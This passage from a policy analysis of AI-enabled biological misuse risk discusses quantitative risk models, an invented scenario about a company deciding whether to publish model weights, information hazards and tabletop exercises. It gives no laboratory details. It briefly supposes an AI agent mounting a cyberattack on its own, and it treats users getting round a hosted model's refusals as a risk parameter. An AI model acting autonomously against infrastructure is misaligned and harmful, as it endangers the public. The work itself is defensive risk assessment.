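Critics doubt that anyone can estimate the inputs these calculations need. Weather forecasters can check their forecasts against the weather every day, but no terrorist has ever caused an epidemic of this kind, so nobody can check these estimates in the same way. If the risk had been 0.15% a year for the past 30 years, the chance of seeing no such epidemic would have been 96%. At 1% a year it would have been 74%, and at 10% a year only 4%. The absence of an epidemic is therefore good evidence against a risk of 10% a year, but it hardly helps to distinguish between Righetti's two estimates.

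In biology, experts have to reason about attacks that have not happened. Anterola and colleagues contrast this with cyber security, where experts can base their judgements on decades of recorded attacks. Cyber security is also where researchers have gone furthest in connecting test scores to risk. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes a preliminary demonstration in which experts translated models' scores on a hacking test into probabilities for a cyber risk model.

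This lack of data affects the attempt rate most. Righetti found about two cases in 30 years of people who might have tried to start an epidemic if they could, which suggests a rate of 0.01 per million science graduates a year. A comparison with attempts to assassinate American presidents gives about 0.1. Righetti's estimate of 0.03 lies between the two, but the choice of comparison is a matter of judgement. Public records may also miss most attempts. They show about one incident involving the poison ricin every three years in the United States, but some of the experts Righetti interviewed thought the true number of people with such intentions was more than ten a year.

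This objection is strong against anyone who presents 1.05% as a measurement, but weaker against the model as a whole. Researchers can test some of the model's inputs in laboratory trials, and governments can check how well suppliers screen their customers. Intelligence agencies may also know more about failed plots than the public does.

### Attackers adapt

In 2006, the US Department of Homeland Security assessed the risk from 28 biological agents using an event tree, a diagram that branches at every step of an attack and has a probability on each branch. A National Research Council committee criticised this approach in a 2008 report, which includes the chapter *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*. The report accepts that event trees suit storms and engineering failures but argues that they are not enough for terrorism, because terrorists study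 the defences and change their plans.

The National Academies committee concluded that the probability of an attacker choosing a particular course should be "an output of analysis, not an input". Suppose, for example, that an attacker can choose between a route with a 10% chance of success and a second with an 8% chance, and that a new safeguard cuts the 10% to 2%. An analyst who assumes the attacker will stick to the first route will report an 80% fall in risk. If the attacker switches to the second, the risk falls by only 20%.

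*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) adds that attackers can investigate their options before deciding. Suppose that each of two safeguards has an independent 50% chance of being faulty and that an attacker needs to get past only one. An analyst who assumes the attacker picks one at random will put the chance of success at 50%. An attacker who can find out which safeguards work will succeed whenever at least one is faulty, which is 75% of the time. Asking analysts to allow for what terrorists know does not solve this. Brown and Cox argue that it may be "worse than useless" when the attacker knows things the analysts do not.

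The committee proposed several alternatives. In one, the defender invests first, the attacker sees the investment and chooses the most damaging response, and the defender then limits the damage. The committee also recommended red teams, groups who play the attacker and try to win. It admitted that its proposed models might all be inadequate on their own. The department disputed parts of the review, including its view of event trees.

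The objection matters more for some uses of Righetti's model than for others. It matters less for the model's main use, estimating how many more people could carry out one kind of attack, because a lone beginner is much less able than a large organisation to probe a country's defences. The model also includes one way attackers might respond to AI, an increase in the number who try. But it would be poor at estimating the effect of a safeguard unless the analyst also worked out what people would do instead. Some might switch from viruses to explosives, which would reduce the risk of an epidemic but still endanger people.

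### Stages depend on each other

Each probability in the model has to assume success at the earlier stages, and Righetti adjusts for this by judgement. About 20% of novices might get past the obstacles outside the laboratory, but those who have already managed the difficult laboratory work are probably unusually able or determined. Righetti writes that this justifies raising the figure to 50%, yet the calculation uses 26%. Using 50% for everyone without a doctorate would raise the risk tenfold, from 0.19% to almost 2%, instead of sevenfold.

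Multiplication can also turn a small difference into a large one. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (Walsh, 2024) demonstrates a five-stage model using data from OpenAI's early trial on planning biological threats. Walsh treats the accuracy scores as probabilities of success and multiplies them, which gives an average of 0.5% for people with the internet alone and 1.7% for those who also had a chatbot. If each successful attack is assumed to cause 100,000 deaths, the chatbot adds 1,200 expected deaths per attempt. An average gain of 28% at each of the five stages is enough to produce this more than threefold rise (1.28^5 ≈ 3.4), and the gains in OpenAI's trial were not statistically significant. Walsh offers the calculation only as an illustration and warns that its parts are not independent. For example, a more severe disease might provoke a stronger public health response, which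 would reduce the harm.

Errors multiply in the same way. If each of six inputs is typically wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and the errors are independent, the product will typically be wrong by a factor of about 15 (3^√6). If all six errors are in the same direction, it will be wrong by a factor of 729. One of Righetti's reviewers complained that the process seemed to compound errors, and added, "I lose track of what I think as I work through". Righetti let reviewers override the model with an overall judgement, which is a sensible precaution.

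### What stated numbers are good for

Defenders of quantified models can accept much of this criticism. Their best reply is that people who refuse to give numbers still make the same judgements, but nobody else can see them. Murray and colleagues argue that a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase harm is very hard to prove wrong, while people can later check a prediction of a tenfold increase. Such checks work better for cyber attacks than for epidemics, because a tenfold rise in an event that almost never happens would take a very long time to notice.

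Their other argument, that using numbers shows where people disagree, applies well to biology. Suppose one official thinks AI could raise the annual risk to 1% and another thinks it will stay at 0.15%. If they fill in Righetti's table, they may find that they agree about how many people would try and disagree only about whether AI can teach laboratory skills. A trial could then help settle the matter. If they disagree about how many people would try, a trial will not help, and they should ask the intelligence services.

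The committee that rejected the government's model still wanted numerical estimates of risk. One of its complaints was that the department had published only relative scores for the agents, which hid how likely or how harmful any attack was. The committee did not think anyone could predict precise levels, but it wanted decision makers to have some sense of the size of the risk. Righetti's ranges meet that standard, since an official could use them to tell a risk of around 1% a year from one of 50%, though not from one of 0.5%.

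## A scenario built step by step

An estimate of annual risk covers the whole world, but most decisions concern a single model or law. In this example, an AI company called Alder is deciding whether to publish the weights of its newest model in February 2028. Alder, its model, its trial and everything that happens to them in 2027 and 2028 are invented.

### Keeping capability and access apart

In 2023 the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) wrote five scenarios for AI in 2030, ahead of that November's AI Safety Summit. According to its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2025), the team treated what AI can do and who can use it as two of five separate uncertainties. The others were safety, the extent of use and global cooperation. Each uncertainty had two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 combinations. The team removed the incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts voted to choose the final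 five.

Two of those five have the top score for capability and opposite scores for access. In "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", companies control the strongest systems, and one system may have become too general for anyone to evaluate fully. In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", the strongest systems are open source, and by 2030 intelligence services know of terrorist groups using them to develop biological weapons.

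The update, GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), has a similar pair at the bottom of the capability scale, "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", which describe almost identical AI. In Slow Burn, defences generally keep pace with attackers. In Open Frontier, open-weight models have nearly caught up with closed ones, defences generally fall behind, and malicious actors could exploit the models' scientific abilities to cause serious harm. This difference can't be attributed to access alone, because the two scenarios also have different scores for the other four uncertainties, including global cooperation. The Alder example varies only capability and access, so that a reader can tell which of them matters.

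GO-Science also left new British government policies out of its scenarios so that officials could use the scenarios to test policies. For the same reason, the variants here cannot differ in Alder's own choice, so "access" means whether another developer has already published a comparable model.

### Filling in the parts

Alder's board meets in January 2028 to choose between publishing the model's weights in February and offering the model only through a hosted service, with refusals and monitoring. The board has decided to withhold the weights if publishing them would raise a beginner's chance of completing the laboratory work by at least 15 percentage points.

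The actor is the untrained group, now four people with about $50,000, who will try again if a new model seems good enough.

The scenario defines its capability threshold as a trial result. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* summarises a 2025 workshop where experts asked for specific, measurable indicators of risk instead of broad hypothetical scenarios. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic finds even its own lower threshold too vague to say with confidence whether a model passes it.

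Alder therefore repeats the 2025 laboratory trial with 160 novices. Half get the internet alone and half also get the model. The model crosses the threshold if it enables at least 15 more people in every 100 to finish the three core tasks, and an unclear result counts as a crossing unless the 95% range excludes 15. The example uses two possible results:

| | Finished with the internet alone | Finished with the model | Extra finishers per 100 people | 95% range | Crossed? |
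|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Weak coach** | 4 of 80 (5%) | 6 of 80 (7.5%) | 2.5 | 6 fewer to 11 more | No |
| **Strong coach** | 4 of 80 (5%) | 20 of 80 (25%) | 20 | 9 to 31 more | Yes |

Alder also has to decide beforehand whether to count people who drop out. In the real trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, AI's effect on the cell-growing exercise was statistically significant only among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. In that group, 80% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 63% of those without it. Alder counts everyone who starts. The choice of task matters even more. If Alder had used computer-based tasks and set the threshold at a doubling of accuracy, the models that Zhang and colleagues tested would already have crossed it.

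The weak result is close to the 7% that Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected from 2026 models. The strong result matches the hypothetical trial result that roughly doubled their estimate of outbreak risk. It is harder to judge whether 25% is believable by late 2027. Rodriguez and colleagues found that in the real trial's DNA exercise, only 29 of the 77 novices with AI began their last attempt at the hands-on work with a plan that could have succeeded, and 12 of those 29 novices (41%) succeeded. If all 60 who requested materials had started with sound plans and had the same success rate, about 25 would have succeeded. That is probably too generous, since those with sound plans may have been more able, and there were two other core tasks to finish. So 25% for the whole sequence is a demanding assumption, though newer models make fewer of the mistakes that spoiled those plans.

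The access condition has precedents. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI compared it with other models on questions about practical biology. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and other leading open-weight models did about as well.

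Reflection, another AI developer, went further and ran a trial with people. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how novices used either its Beam model or the existing model Kimi K3 to plan part of a biological attack on paper. The trial was too small for a statistically significant result. One person with Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's combined score. A reliable comparison would need a much larger trial.

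The dates follow from the measured open-weight lag and the earlier assumption about preparation time. In the two strong-coach variants, a closed model from another company first reaches that level in July 2027. With a lag of 4 to 10 months, somebody publishes an equally good open-weight model between November 2027 and May 2028. The group then needs 6 to 24 months to prepare.

Some barriers remain however capable the model is. The group has to stay together, get what it needs from a supplier, avoid attention and carry out a release. In the example, suppliers' checks on customers are voluntary until a fictional law makes them compulsory on 1 October 2028.

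The defenders are alert but imperfect. Alder's hosted service suspends suspicious accounts within weeks, but no one is required to tell the police. Gounder (2026) points out in *Anthropic report* that, in the real world, Anthropic acted voluntarily when it blocked the five biology cases on its service. The group's supplier asks no questions before October 2028. One member's relative notices something and calls the police two months after the order.

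### Four variants

**Weak coach, no comparable model to download.** No company reports a strong trial result in 2027. Alder's trial ends in December, with 6 of 80 participants finishing. The board finds no comparable model available for download, and Alder publishes its model in February 2028. The group downloads it that week, gets about as far in the laboratory as it did in 2026, and stops in July without contacting a supplier.

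**Weak coach, a comparable model already public.** A rival publishes a model of similar ability in November 2027, and the group starts using it. Alder's trial gives the weak result in December, and Alder publishes in February. The group finds the new model no better than the one it has and splits up in April. In September a university repeats the trial with modified versions of both models and gets the same result.

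**A closed model can coach novices, and no downloadable model matches it.** In July 2027, a closed model enables a quarter of novices to finish its developer's trial. Alder gets the same result in December with a model it had planned to publish. If Alder publishes the model in February 2028, the group gets through the laboratory stage in September and places its order before the law changes. The relative calls the police in November, and they arrive before the group releases anything. If Alder only hosts the model, the group opens an account in February, meets repeated refusals and loses the account in March, which leaves it where it was in 2026.

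**In this scenario, the coach is strong and a comparable model is already public.** The closed model passes its trial in July 2027, and a rival publishes an equally good model in November. By the time Alder's board meets, the group has been working with the rival's model for two months. The board learns from Alder's own trial result, in December, how capable the rival's model probably is. The group finishes the laboratory stage and places its order in June 2028, and the relative calls the police in August. Alder's decision does not change any of these dates.

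If the trial's finishing rates apply to the group, the board can compare the two choices in each variant:

| Variant | Group's chance if Alder publishes | Group's chance if Alder only hosts | Effect of publishing | What the board does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak coach, nothing comparable | 7.5% | 5% | 2.5 points | Publishes |
| Weak coach, comparable model public | 7.5% | 7.5% | None | Publishes |
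| Strong coach, nothing comparable | 25% | 5% | 20 points | Withholds the weights |
| Strong coach, comparable model public | 25% | 25% | None | Publishes |

The board withholds the weights in only one variant. A strong trial result is necessary for that decision but not enough, because the board reverses it after a rival's release in November, even though Alder's model is unchanged. Most of the argument about whether Alder should publish is therefore about what other companies have done or are about to do.

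The last variant is at least as dangerous as the third, but Alder's choice hardly affects it. A government using the same table should worry about both variants with a strong coach, and should put its effort into suppliers' checks in the last one.

"None" is also a little too simple. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), comparing a model with existing ones at release does not settle how much harm it could do later, because users can train it further and weaken its protections. Alder's model might be easier to adapt than the rival's, or run on cheaper hardware. The board could test for both before publishing.

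### What a six-month delay would change

If Alder has the strong coach, finds nothing comparable to download, and postpones publication from February to August 2028, every later date in the group's plan becomes six months later. The earliest month the group could be ready to place an order moves from August 2028 to February 2029, and the latest from February to August 2030.

Those six months are worth something only if a barrier gets stronger in the meantime. In the example that barrier is the law on suppliers' checks. If every preparation time from 6 to 24 months is equally likely, the chance that the group is ready before the checks become compulsory is:

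| Checks become compulsory | Alder publishes in February 2028 | Alder publishes in August 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2028 | 11% | 0% |
| April 2029 | 44% | 11% |
| Never | 100% | 100% |

If the law arrives on time, the delay matters only for an unusually fast group, and two months would have been long enough. If the law is six months late, the delay's benefit triples from 11 points to 33. Without the law, the delay only postpones the risk.

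Alder also cannot count on the full six months. The closed model reached this level in July 2027, so by the assumed lag another developer will probably publish an equally capable model by May 2028. That reduces the real delay to three months at most, and if the law is late, the group's chance of being ready in time is 28%, not 11%. Researchers who wanted to use or check Alder's model would still have to wait until August. A board considering a delay should therefore first ask the government when the law will take effect.

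### Checking the example

The story in which the group causes an outbreak has at least eight conditions. The members must want to try again, run the model, keep going, finish the laboratory work, get past suppliers, escape the police, carry out a release and then see the disease spread. With the strong coach and Righetti's figures for persistence (one in six) and for the obstacles outside the laboratory (26%), the group's chance of getting as far as an attack is:

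1/6 × 25% × 26% ≈ 1.1%

With the internet alone it is about 0.2%.

Alder's decision depends on far fewer conditions. The model must help beginners about as much as the trial suggests, and there must be no comparable model available for download. The table's 5% also assumes that Alder's refusals keep the group out completely. If the group had a one-in-four chance of getting round them, its chance with a hosted model would be 10% (a quarter of 25% plus three-quarters of 5%). The effect of publishing would fall to 15 points, exactly the board's limit. If the refusals were any less reliable, the board would have to publish under its own rule. Poor safeguards would then count as a reason to remove them altogether, when the sensible response is to improve them before offering the model to anyone.

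The trial also rests on the assumption that its three core tasks are a fair test of what an attacker needs. Most of Parry and colleagues' forecasters thought that success in these tasks would correlate with success in the complete job. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that the simplest path to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, and that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on attackers' inexperience. If they are right, the weak result is less reassuring than it looks. Their argument does not show how many beginners would manage even the simplest path, so Alder should report the result for each task as well as for the whole sequence.

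The last check is to write the opposite story. In February 2028 Alder publishes the strong coach, when nothing comparable is available. The group downloads it, quarrels about money and breaks up in April. Colleges use the model to train laboratory technicians, and a hospital in a poor country uses it to set up a diagnostic service. In December a newspaper questions whether the concern about the model was justified.

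By the rough calculation, something like this is about 99% likely, and it would be nearly as likely if publishing had been a serious mistake. A quiet 2028 would therefore be very weak evidence that the board had chosen well. Unlike the other variants, the story also gives the board an idea of what publication is good for. GO-Science left largely benign futures out of its 2023 set because it wanted hard cases for testing policy. In 2026 it added "Augmented Growth", partly to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities.

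### When a scenario helps an attacker

A misuse scenario may inform people who might carry it out. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A fictional scenario can still contain true information, such as which real safeguard is weakest.

The most obvious hazard is specific data, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence, which no policy scenario needs. Bostrom's "attention hazard" is harder to avoid. Someone who wants to do harm has many options and does not know which is best. An analyst who picks out the most promising one has done part of the search for them, even if every fact was already public. Better analysis helps them more. Bostrom also describes an "evocation hazard", in which a vivid account has psychological effects that a dry one would not. A gripping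 story about the group's success would carry both hazards.

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the information seemed entirely benign. When countries publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan took this as a sign that Western powers thought the weapons useful, and went on to develop and use its own.

How much a scenario should withhold depends on who the attackers are. Lewis and colleagues reason that a few sophisticated attackers probably know an easily discovered idea already, so publishing it adds little risk and may help defenders. With many unskilled attackers, publicising even an easy idea can help some of them past an obstacle they would not have overcome alone. A scenario about the untrained group should therefore withhold more than one about a state, although the state is far more capable.

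The Alder example names the stages of the attack but does not describe them. Readers learn that the supplier asks no questions, but not what the group ordered or from whom. Adding these details would not change the table of decisions. An author should leave out any technical detail that does not affect a decision.

An author may also find a real weakness while working out what could go wrong. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* advises against proving it in a laboratory, because doing so can add to the hazard. Researchers should take as few steps as possible towards anything harmful, and leave any biological work to professionals with suitable security.

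Sometimes a sensitive detail does affect the decision. For example, the board might need to know why the authors believe suppliers would miss the order. The authors can put that evidence in a restricted annex and keep the resulting assumption in the public version. They should agree with a biosecurity reviewer on what goes where before they start writing because, as Lewis and colleagues warn, a late, public argument over secrecy draws attention to the sensitive material. The reviewer reads the draft before anyone circulates it. The annex goes to named people who need it to judge the scenario, and they state publicly whether it supports the assumption.

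Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise, and they withheld its genetic sequence as a precaution, which limited how many groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories received samples of the bacteria, their results contradicted the claim about antitoxins. Clumsy secrecy can also make people curious. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

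Companies have another reason to like annexes, which is that they can use them to hide weak evidence as well as dangerous evidence. If Alder chose who could see its trial results, a critic could not check whether "6 of 80" was an honest count. An attacker gains nothing from knowing how many people finished, so Alder should publish that number, along with its counting rules and the number who dropped out. The transcripts of the model's most helpful answers belong in the annex, and someone other than Alder should choose who reads them.

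## Playing scenarios out in tabletop exercises

In the Alder scenario, the author decides what each person does. In a tabletop exercise, participants who hold or have held those people's jobs make some of the decisions, and they may decide differently than the author expected.

### How an exercise works

The hosts write a premise, a situation that participants must accept for a few hours, and reveal it in stages called moves or turns. A facilitator presents each move, answers questions and steers the discussion towards the decisions the hosts want to study. Notetakers record what people say, and the hosts then write a report.

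*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes the standard format of RAND's "Day After AGI" series. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.) Ten to 16 people meet for two hours, without preparation, to discuss a crisis set 12 to 18 months ahead. Some groups play members of the US National Security Council, while others speak as themselves. The crisis usually gets worse in the second turn, and participants then look back at their first recommendations. Some groups also "backcast", or work out what anyone could have done beforehand to prevent the crisis.

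The roles people play affect what they argue for. FP Analytics' *Fighting ‘Smart’ Pandemics* (2024) describes an exercise alongside the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, in which 24 leaders played governments and organisations such as Kenya, China and the World Health Organization. While the fictional disease was spreading, the teams playing poorer countries concentrated on getting vaccines and protective equipment. In the second move, participants learned that an anarchist group had created the virus with the help of AI, and the discussion turned to laboratory security and weapons inspections. The hosts then asked everyone to step out of their roles and give their own views. This last stage matters because participants can only guess what the government or organisation they are playing would do.

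An exercise about Alder could bring together a company executive, a supplier's compliance officer and a police commander. The first move might be the trial result in December 2027, and the second might be the relative's call to the police. The scenario assumes that the police act on that call, but a real commander might say that a relative's suspicions do not justify a search. The author would then have to rewrite the ending.

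### The Munich exercise of February 2025

The Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Munich Security Conference ran their fifth joint exercise at the 2025 conference. The 14 participants included the chair of CEPI, the director of the German army's microbiology institute, the founder of the AI organisation Concordia AI and two senior people from Twist Bioscience, which makes synthetic DNA. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) describes the scenario and the discussion.

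The attackers are KILL-9, an extremist group in the fictional country of Ankovia. They have money, trained virologists and apocalyptic aims, and they expect to survive the pandemic in a well-stocked rural compound. They pose as a biotechnology start-up to buy what they need, and use biological tools to help engineer a virus. Participants learn this gradually:

| Date in the story | Cases | Deaths | What participants learn |
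|---|---|---|---|
| 15 July 2026 | 54,712 | 821 | A new virus has reached 13 countries, and investigators suspect a deliberate release |
| 12 August 2026 | 363,333 | 9,715 | The authorities have identified KILL-9 and confirmed that it used biological tools |
| 14 August 2027 | 856,763,136 | 60,206,021 | Vaccination is starting, and the participants now sit on a commission of inquiry |

The participants agreed that the scenario was plausible, that AI was lowering the barriers to making biological weapons, and that existing institutions, such as the Biological Weapons Convention, were not equipped to respond. None of them wanted to wait before acting. They broadly agreed that only technically sophisticated groups could currently do what KILL-9 did, but thought that less skilled groups might soon be able to.

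Participants disagreed about which barriers to misuse would remain. They discussed a near future in which a user describes a goal to a language model, which then directs biological tools and robotic laboratories to carry it out. But some argued that AI would not remove certain obstacles, such as obtaining equipment and materials and having the tacit knowledge to use them. Participants also disagreed about how much AI would help states. One thought that governments rarely lack the expertise to make biological weapons and so need AI less, while others stressed that AI could still make a state's weapons more effective.

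As members of the fictional commission, the participants then assessed six ways to prevent the misuse of biological tools:

| Measure | Would it work? | Is it feasible? | Overall view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed access | Moderately to highly effective | Yes | The most promising option |
| Screening built into the tools | Medium to high | Medium | Valuable, but the technology is immature |
| Incentives, such as conditions on research grants | Could be especially effective nationally | More so nationally than internationally | Supported |
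| Codes of conduct | Doubtful against determined attackers | Relatively easy | Debated |
| Penalties and sanctions | Opinion divided | Doubtful internationally | The most controversial option |
| Controls on training data | Opinion divided | Low | Most would reject them or allow them only in very limited cases |

Built-in screening blocks a tool's designs if they resemble known dangers, or refers them to a person. One participant said the current versions "aren't very good". Participants thought managed access, in which developers check users before giving them a tool, would be unlikely to hold back science if developers did it properly.

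The high rating for managed access is surprising given the story. KILL-9 had real scientists and a company convincing enough to fool its suppliers, so it might also have satisfied a tool developer who asked for an affiliation and a project description. The rating makes sense if developers would check more thoroughly than those suppliers did, or if managed access is mainly meant to stop less capable groups.

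The low rating for data controls deserves little weight. The hosts described a measure that would cover only data not yet public or not yet in existence, but participants objected mainly that the data are already in countless public databases. They hardly discussed the kinds of data the measure would cover.

### RAND's Viral Uplift exercises

RAND used a different premise and many more people. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs with a total of 119 senior officials, analysts and subject experts. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, and participants have to respond while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons.

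Their recommendations consistently depended on how they judged four issues. The first was whether AI is a "force multiplier" or a "game changer" for biological threats. If AI only makes existing weapons programmes more effective, a government can mostly strengthen what it already does, such as intelligence work and export controls. But those measures may target the wrong people if AI lets new kinds of actor build weapons.

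Participants also had to judge whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on particular attackers. The answer depends heavily on access, because restrictions achieve little once anyone can download a capable enough model. Third, participants had to make judgements about escalation and deterrence, including how far another country could go towards such a weapon before the United States threatened or used force. Finally, they had to judge how much scientific and commercial progress to give up for security.

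Knowing that recommendations depend on these questions helps researchers choose what to study, even though no exercise can settle them. For example, a laboratory trial could provide evidence on whether AI creates new kinds of attacker.

Smith and colleagues found the same pattern in another of the series' scenarios, a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. Participants who blamed China wanted to prepare for a military confrontation, while those who suspected an AI agent acting on its own wanted China's help to contain it. The government could hardly do both, so participants also looked for "no-regret" measures, worth taking whoever was responsible.

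Participants in the Viral Uplift runs named better biological surveillance and early warning as the most important capability to develop. These systems look for signs of new outbreaks, for example in hospital records or wastewater. Surveillance is close to a no-regret measure because a government needs to detect an outbreak early whether it began with an accident, a terrorist or a foreign army. This may help explain why participants who disagreed about so much else ranked it first.

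The premise probably also led participants to favor surveillance, which is an obvious thing to want once a pandemic has begun. In FP Analytics' exercise, participants who had learned how the attackers made their virus called for urgent screening of DNA orders. If a scenario stopped while the attackers were still trying to buy materials, participants would probably rank checks by suppliers higher.

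The "Day After" format also asks participants what capabilities they wish they had, without making them pay for any, so every run will produce a list of things for the government to build, whatever the scenario. A ranking would be more informative, but a better test would give participants a fixed budget and make them say what they would cut.

### What an exercise is evidence of

The Munich report's first finding, that the scenario is "plausible", is weak evidence that anything like it is likely. The hosts wrote the scenario and chose the people who judged it, and those people had just spent the exercise treating it as real. Experts tend to find stories more believable after working through them in detail, as Tetlock found with political forecasters. Severance and colleagues report that several participants themselves described the scenario as the kind that worries security professionals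 despite its "assumed low probability".

The group's agreement would have been stronger evidence if it had included a known sceptic, such as Ouagrham-Gormley. The hosts could also have asked each participant privately for a probability before the first move and again after the last, to see how far the story itself had changed people's minds.

The 60 million deaths come from a model whose inputs the designers set, so they are not a finding. The designers based the virus's rate of spread on real outbreaks and assumed that masks, distancing and similar measures would cut it by 40% after 30 days. This is more careful than Dark Winter, which kept a high rate of spread throughout. But the designers simply chose 10% as the share of infected people who would die without a ventilator. If they had chosen 1%, the same 857 million cases would have caused at most 8.6 million deaths. They also had the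 vaccine arrive after 400 days, whereas FP Analytics' fictional vaccine was ready about seven months after its outbreak began.

The hosts' interests also matter. Severance and colleagues state that the recommendations are their own and may not reflect the participants' views. One recommendation suggests more international support for forums such as the AIxBio Global Forum, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative founded. Two of the 14 participants came from a DNA synthesis company, and several participants praised that industry's voluntary screening as a model for AI developers. They may well be right, and people who run such screening know more about it than most, but the claim would be stronger with support from someone who has less of a stake in it.

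Arnold and Mauroni (2026), in *Possible Is Not Plausible*, criticise hypothetical scenarios more broadly. They argue that AI-enabled biological weapons dominate the headlines while Russia is actually using a chemical weapon in Ukraine, and that speculation by people from neighbouring fields has displaced expertise on unconventional weapons. They are right that an exercise about one threat gives no reason to prioritise it over others. Their point about expertise applies less well to the Munich exercise, whose participants included biosecurity and microbiology specialists. They also regret the loss of the annual meetings that US Strategic Command hosted from 2008 to 2017, where policy and technical staff worked on such problems together. A good exercise can partly replace those meetings by bringing the two groups together.

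Participants' disagreements are better evidence than their agreement about the premise, because when people hear the same story and still differ, the story probably did not determine their answers. The split in Munich over the remaining barriers matches researchers' dispute about tacit knowledge, which suggests that senior decision makers had not resolved that dispute either. A report that gave only the group's consensus would have hidden the disagreement.

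Gaps in a response are also useful findings because people can check them afterwards. If no participant knows whether an AI company must report a suspicious user to the police, a lawyer can look it up. In RAND's cyberattack scenario, participants in all four runs doubted that the government could shut down the affected systems on a large scale. Officials could investigate whether such a shutdown is possible without deciding how likely the attack is.

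Some apparent gaps only reflect who took part. One of those four runs had 11 analysts, nine of them junior, and one current or former government official. If such a group cannot name a plan for shutting down infected machines, one may still exist somewhere they have never worked. All 11 participants in another run were current or former officials, so their doubts carry more weight.

Rich Girven, one of RAND's designers and a co-author of the Viral Uplift report, answers critics who find such scenarios far-fetched by writing of the series that "the goal is not prediction but preparedness". By late 2025 the team had run 52 exercises using nine scenarios, to find out which decisions, capabilities and plans a government might need. Preparedness is a reasonable defence of running them, since a fire drill can reveal a locked exit even if the building never burns down. But a government has time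 and money for only a few exercises, and it needs some estimate of likelihood from elsewhere to choose between them. If the goal is preparedness, hosts also have a good reason not to lead with the finding that a scenario is "plausible".

### Changing one condition at a time

Hosts often repeat an exercise, but they mostly change only the participants. FP Analytics' *Battling Biothreats* (2023) reports that running one simulation three times with different participants revealed a range of possible strategies. Repeating a scenario this way shows which reactions are common and which belong to one unusual group, but not whether participants would have decided differently if the AI had been weaker or harder to obtain.

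Sometimes the scenario also changes between runs. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes an earlier "Day After" exercise about a conflict with Iran, which RAND ran six times in evolving versions. Smith and colleagues also made small changes between runs to sharpen the discussion. Such changes are sensible if the aim is a good discussion, but if the participants and the scenario both change, nobody can tell which of them caused a different result.

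Repeating an exercise does not solve this problem. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, an exercise about possible AI futures, played over four years. It uses the experience of the people who ran the games to identify recurring patterns, such as the destabilising effect of races between developers. These patterns are worth knowing about, but the rules of the game may have produced some of them.

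A more informative design would vary only one threshold or access condition and assign participants to the versions at random. In the Alder example, half the groups could learn that the model is a strong coach and that nothing comparable is available to download. The other half would get the same briefing, except that a rival has already published an equally good model. Withholding Alder's weights would make a large difference in the first version and almost none in the second. If groups recommended withholding them equally often in both, they would probably be reacting to how frightening the model sounds rather than to what withholding would achieve. Another pair of versions could keep access constant and change the trial result from 6 of 80 novices to 20 of 80.

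No published exercise on biological AI appears to have done this. Smith and colleagues propose something similar for future runs of the cyberattack scenario, in which participants might be able to trace the attack quickly or infrastructure might be better protected. These changes would test how much the defences help, and the same method would work for AI capability and access.

Researchers have varied such conditions outside tabletop exercises. RAND (2024) varied access to AI by having teams write attack plans with or without a language model, but it measured how well the teams planned, not what officials would do. Parry and colleagues varied a threshold by asking forecasters about different trial results, but their survey involved no policy decisions.

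Ten runs, the number RAND held for Viral Uplift, would be enough to detect only a very large effect. Suppose that five groups get each version of the Alder exercise. If all five recommend withholding the weights in one version and none do in the other, chance alone would produce a split that extreme less than 1% of the time. If the result is four groups against one, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a fifth of the time.

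Individual answers would provide more data. If 120 people each wrote down a recommendation before any discussion, with 60 reading each version of the briefing, a result of 50% in favour of withholding in one group and 70% in the other would be a statistically significant difference. Once the discussion starts, people in the same room influence each other, so their answers no longer count as separate observations. According to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, the institute's AGI centre has run hundreds of simulations, so it could probably find enough participants. The main extra work would be writing a second version of the briefing and giving people five minutes to write down their answers.

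## Turning scenarios into decisions agreed in advance

An official may leave an exercise convinced that suppliers should check their customers sooner, and then do nothing for a year. Scenarios and exercises don't commit anyone to act on their conclusions. To turn them into decisions, someone has to write down which observation will lead to which action, and the people who would have to act must agree to it beforehand.

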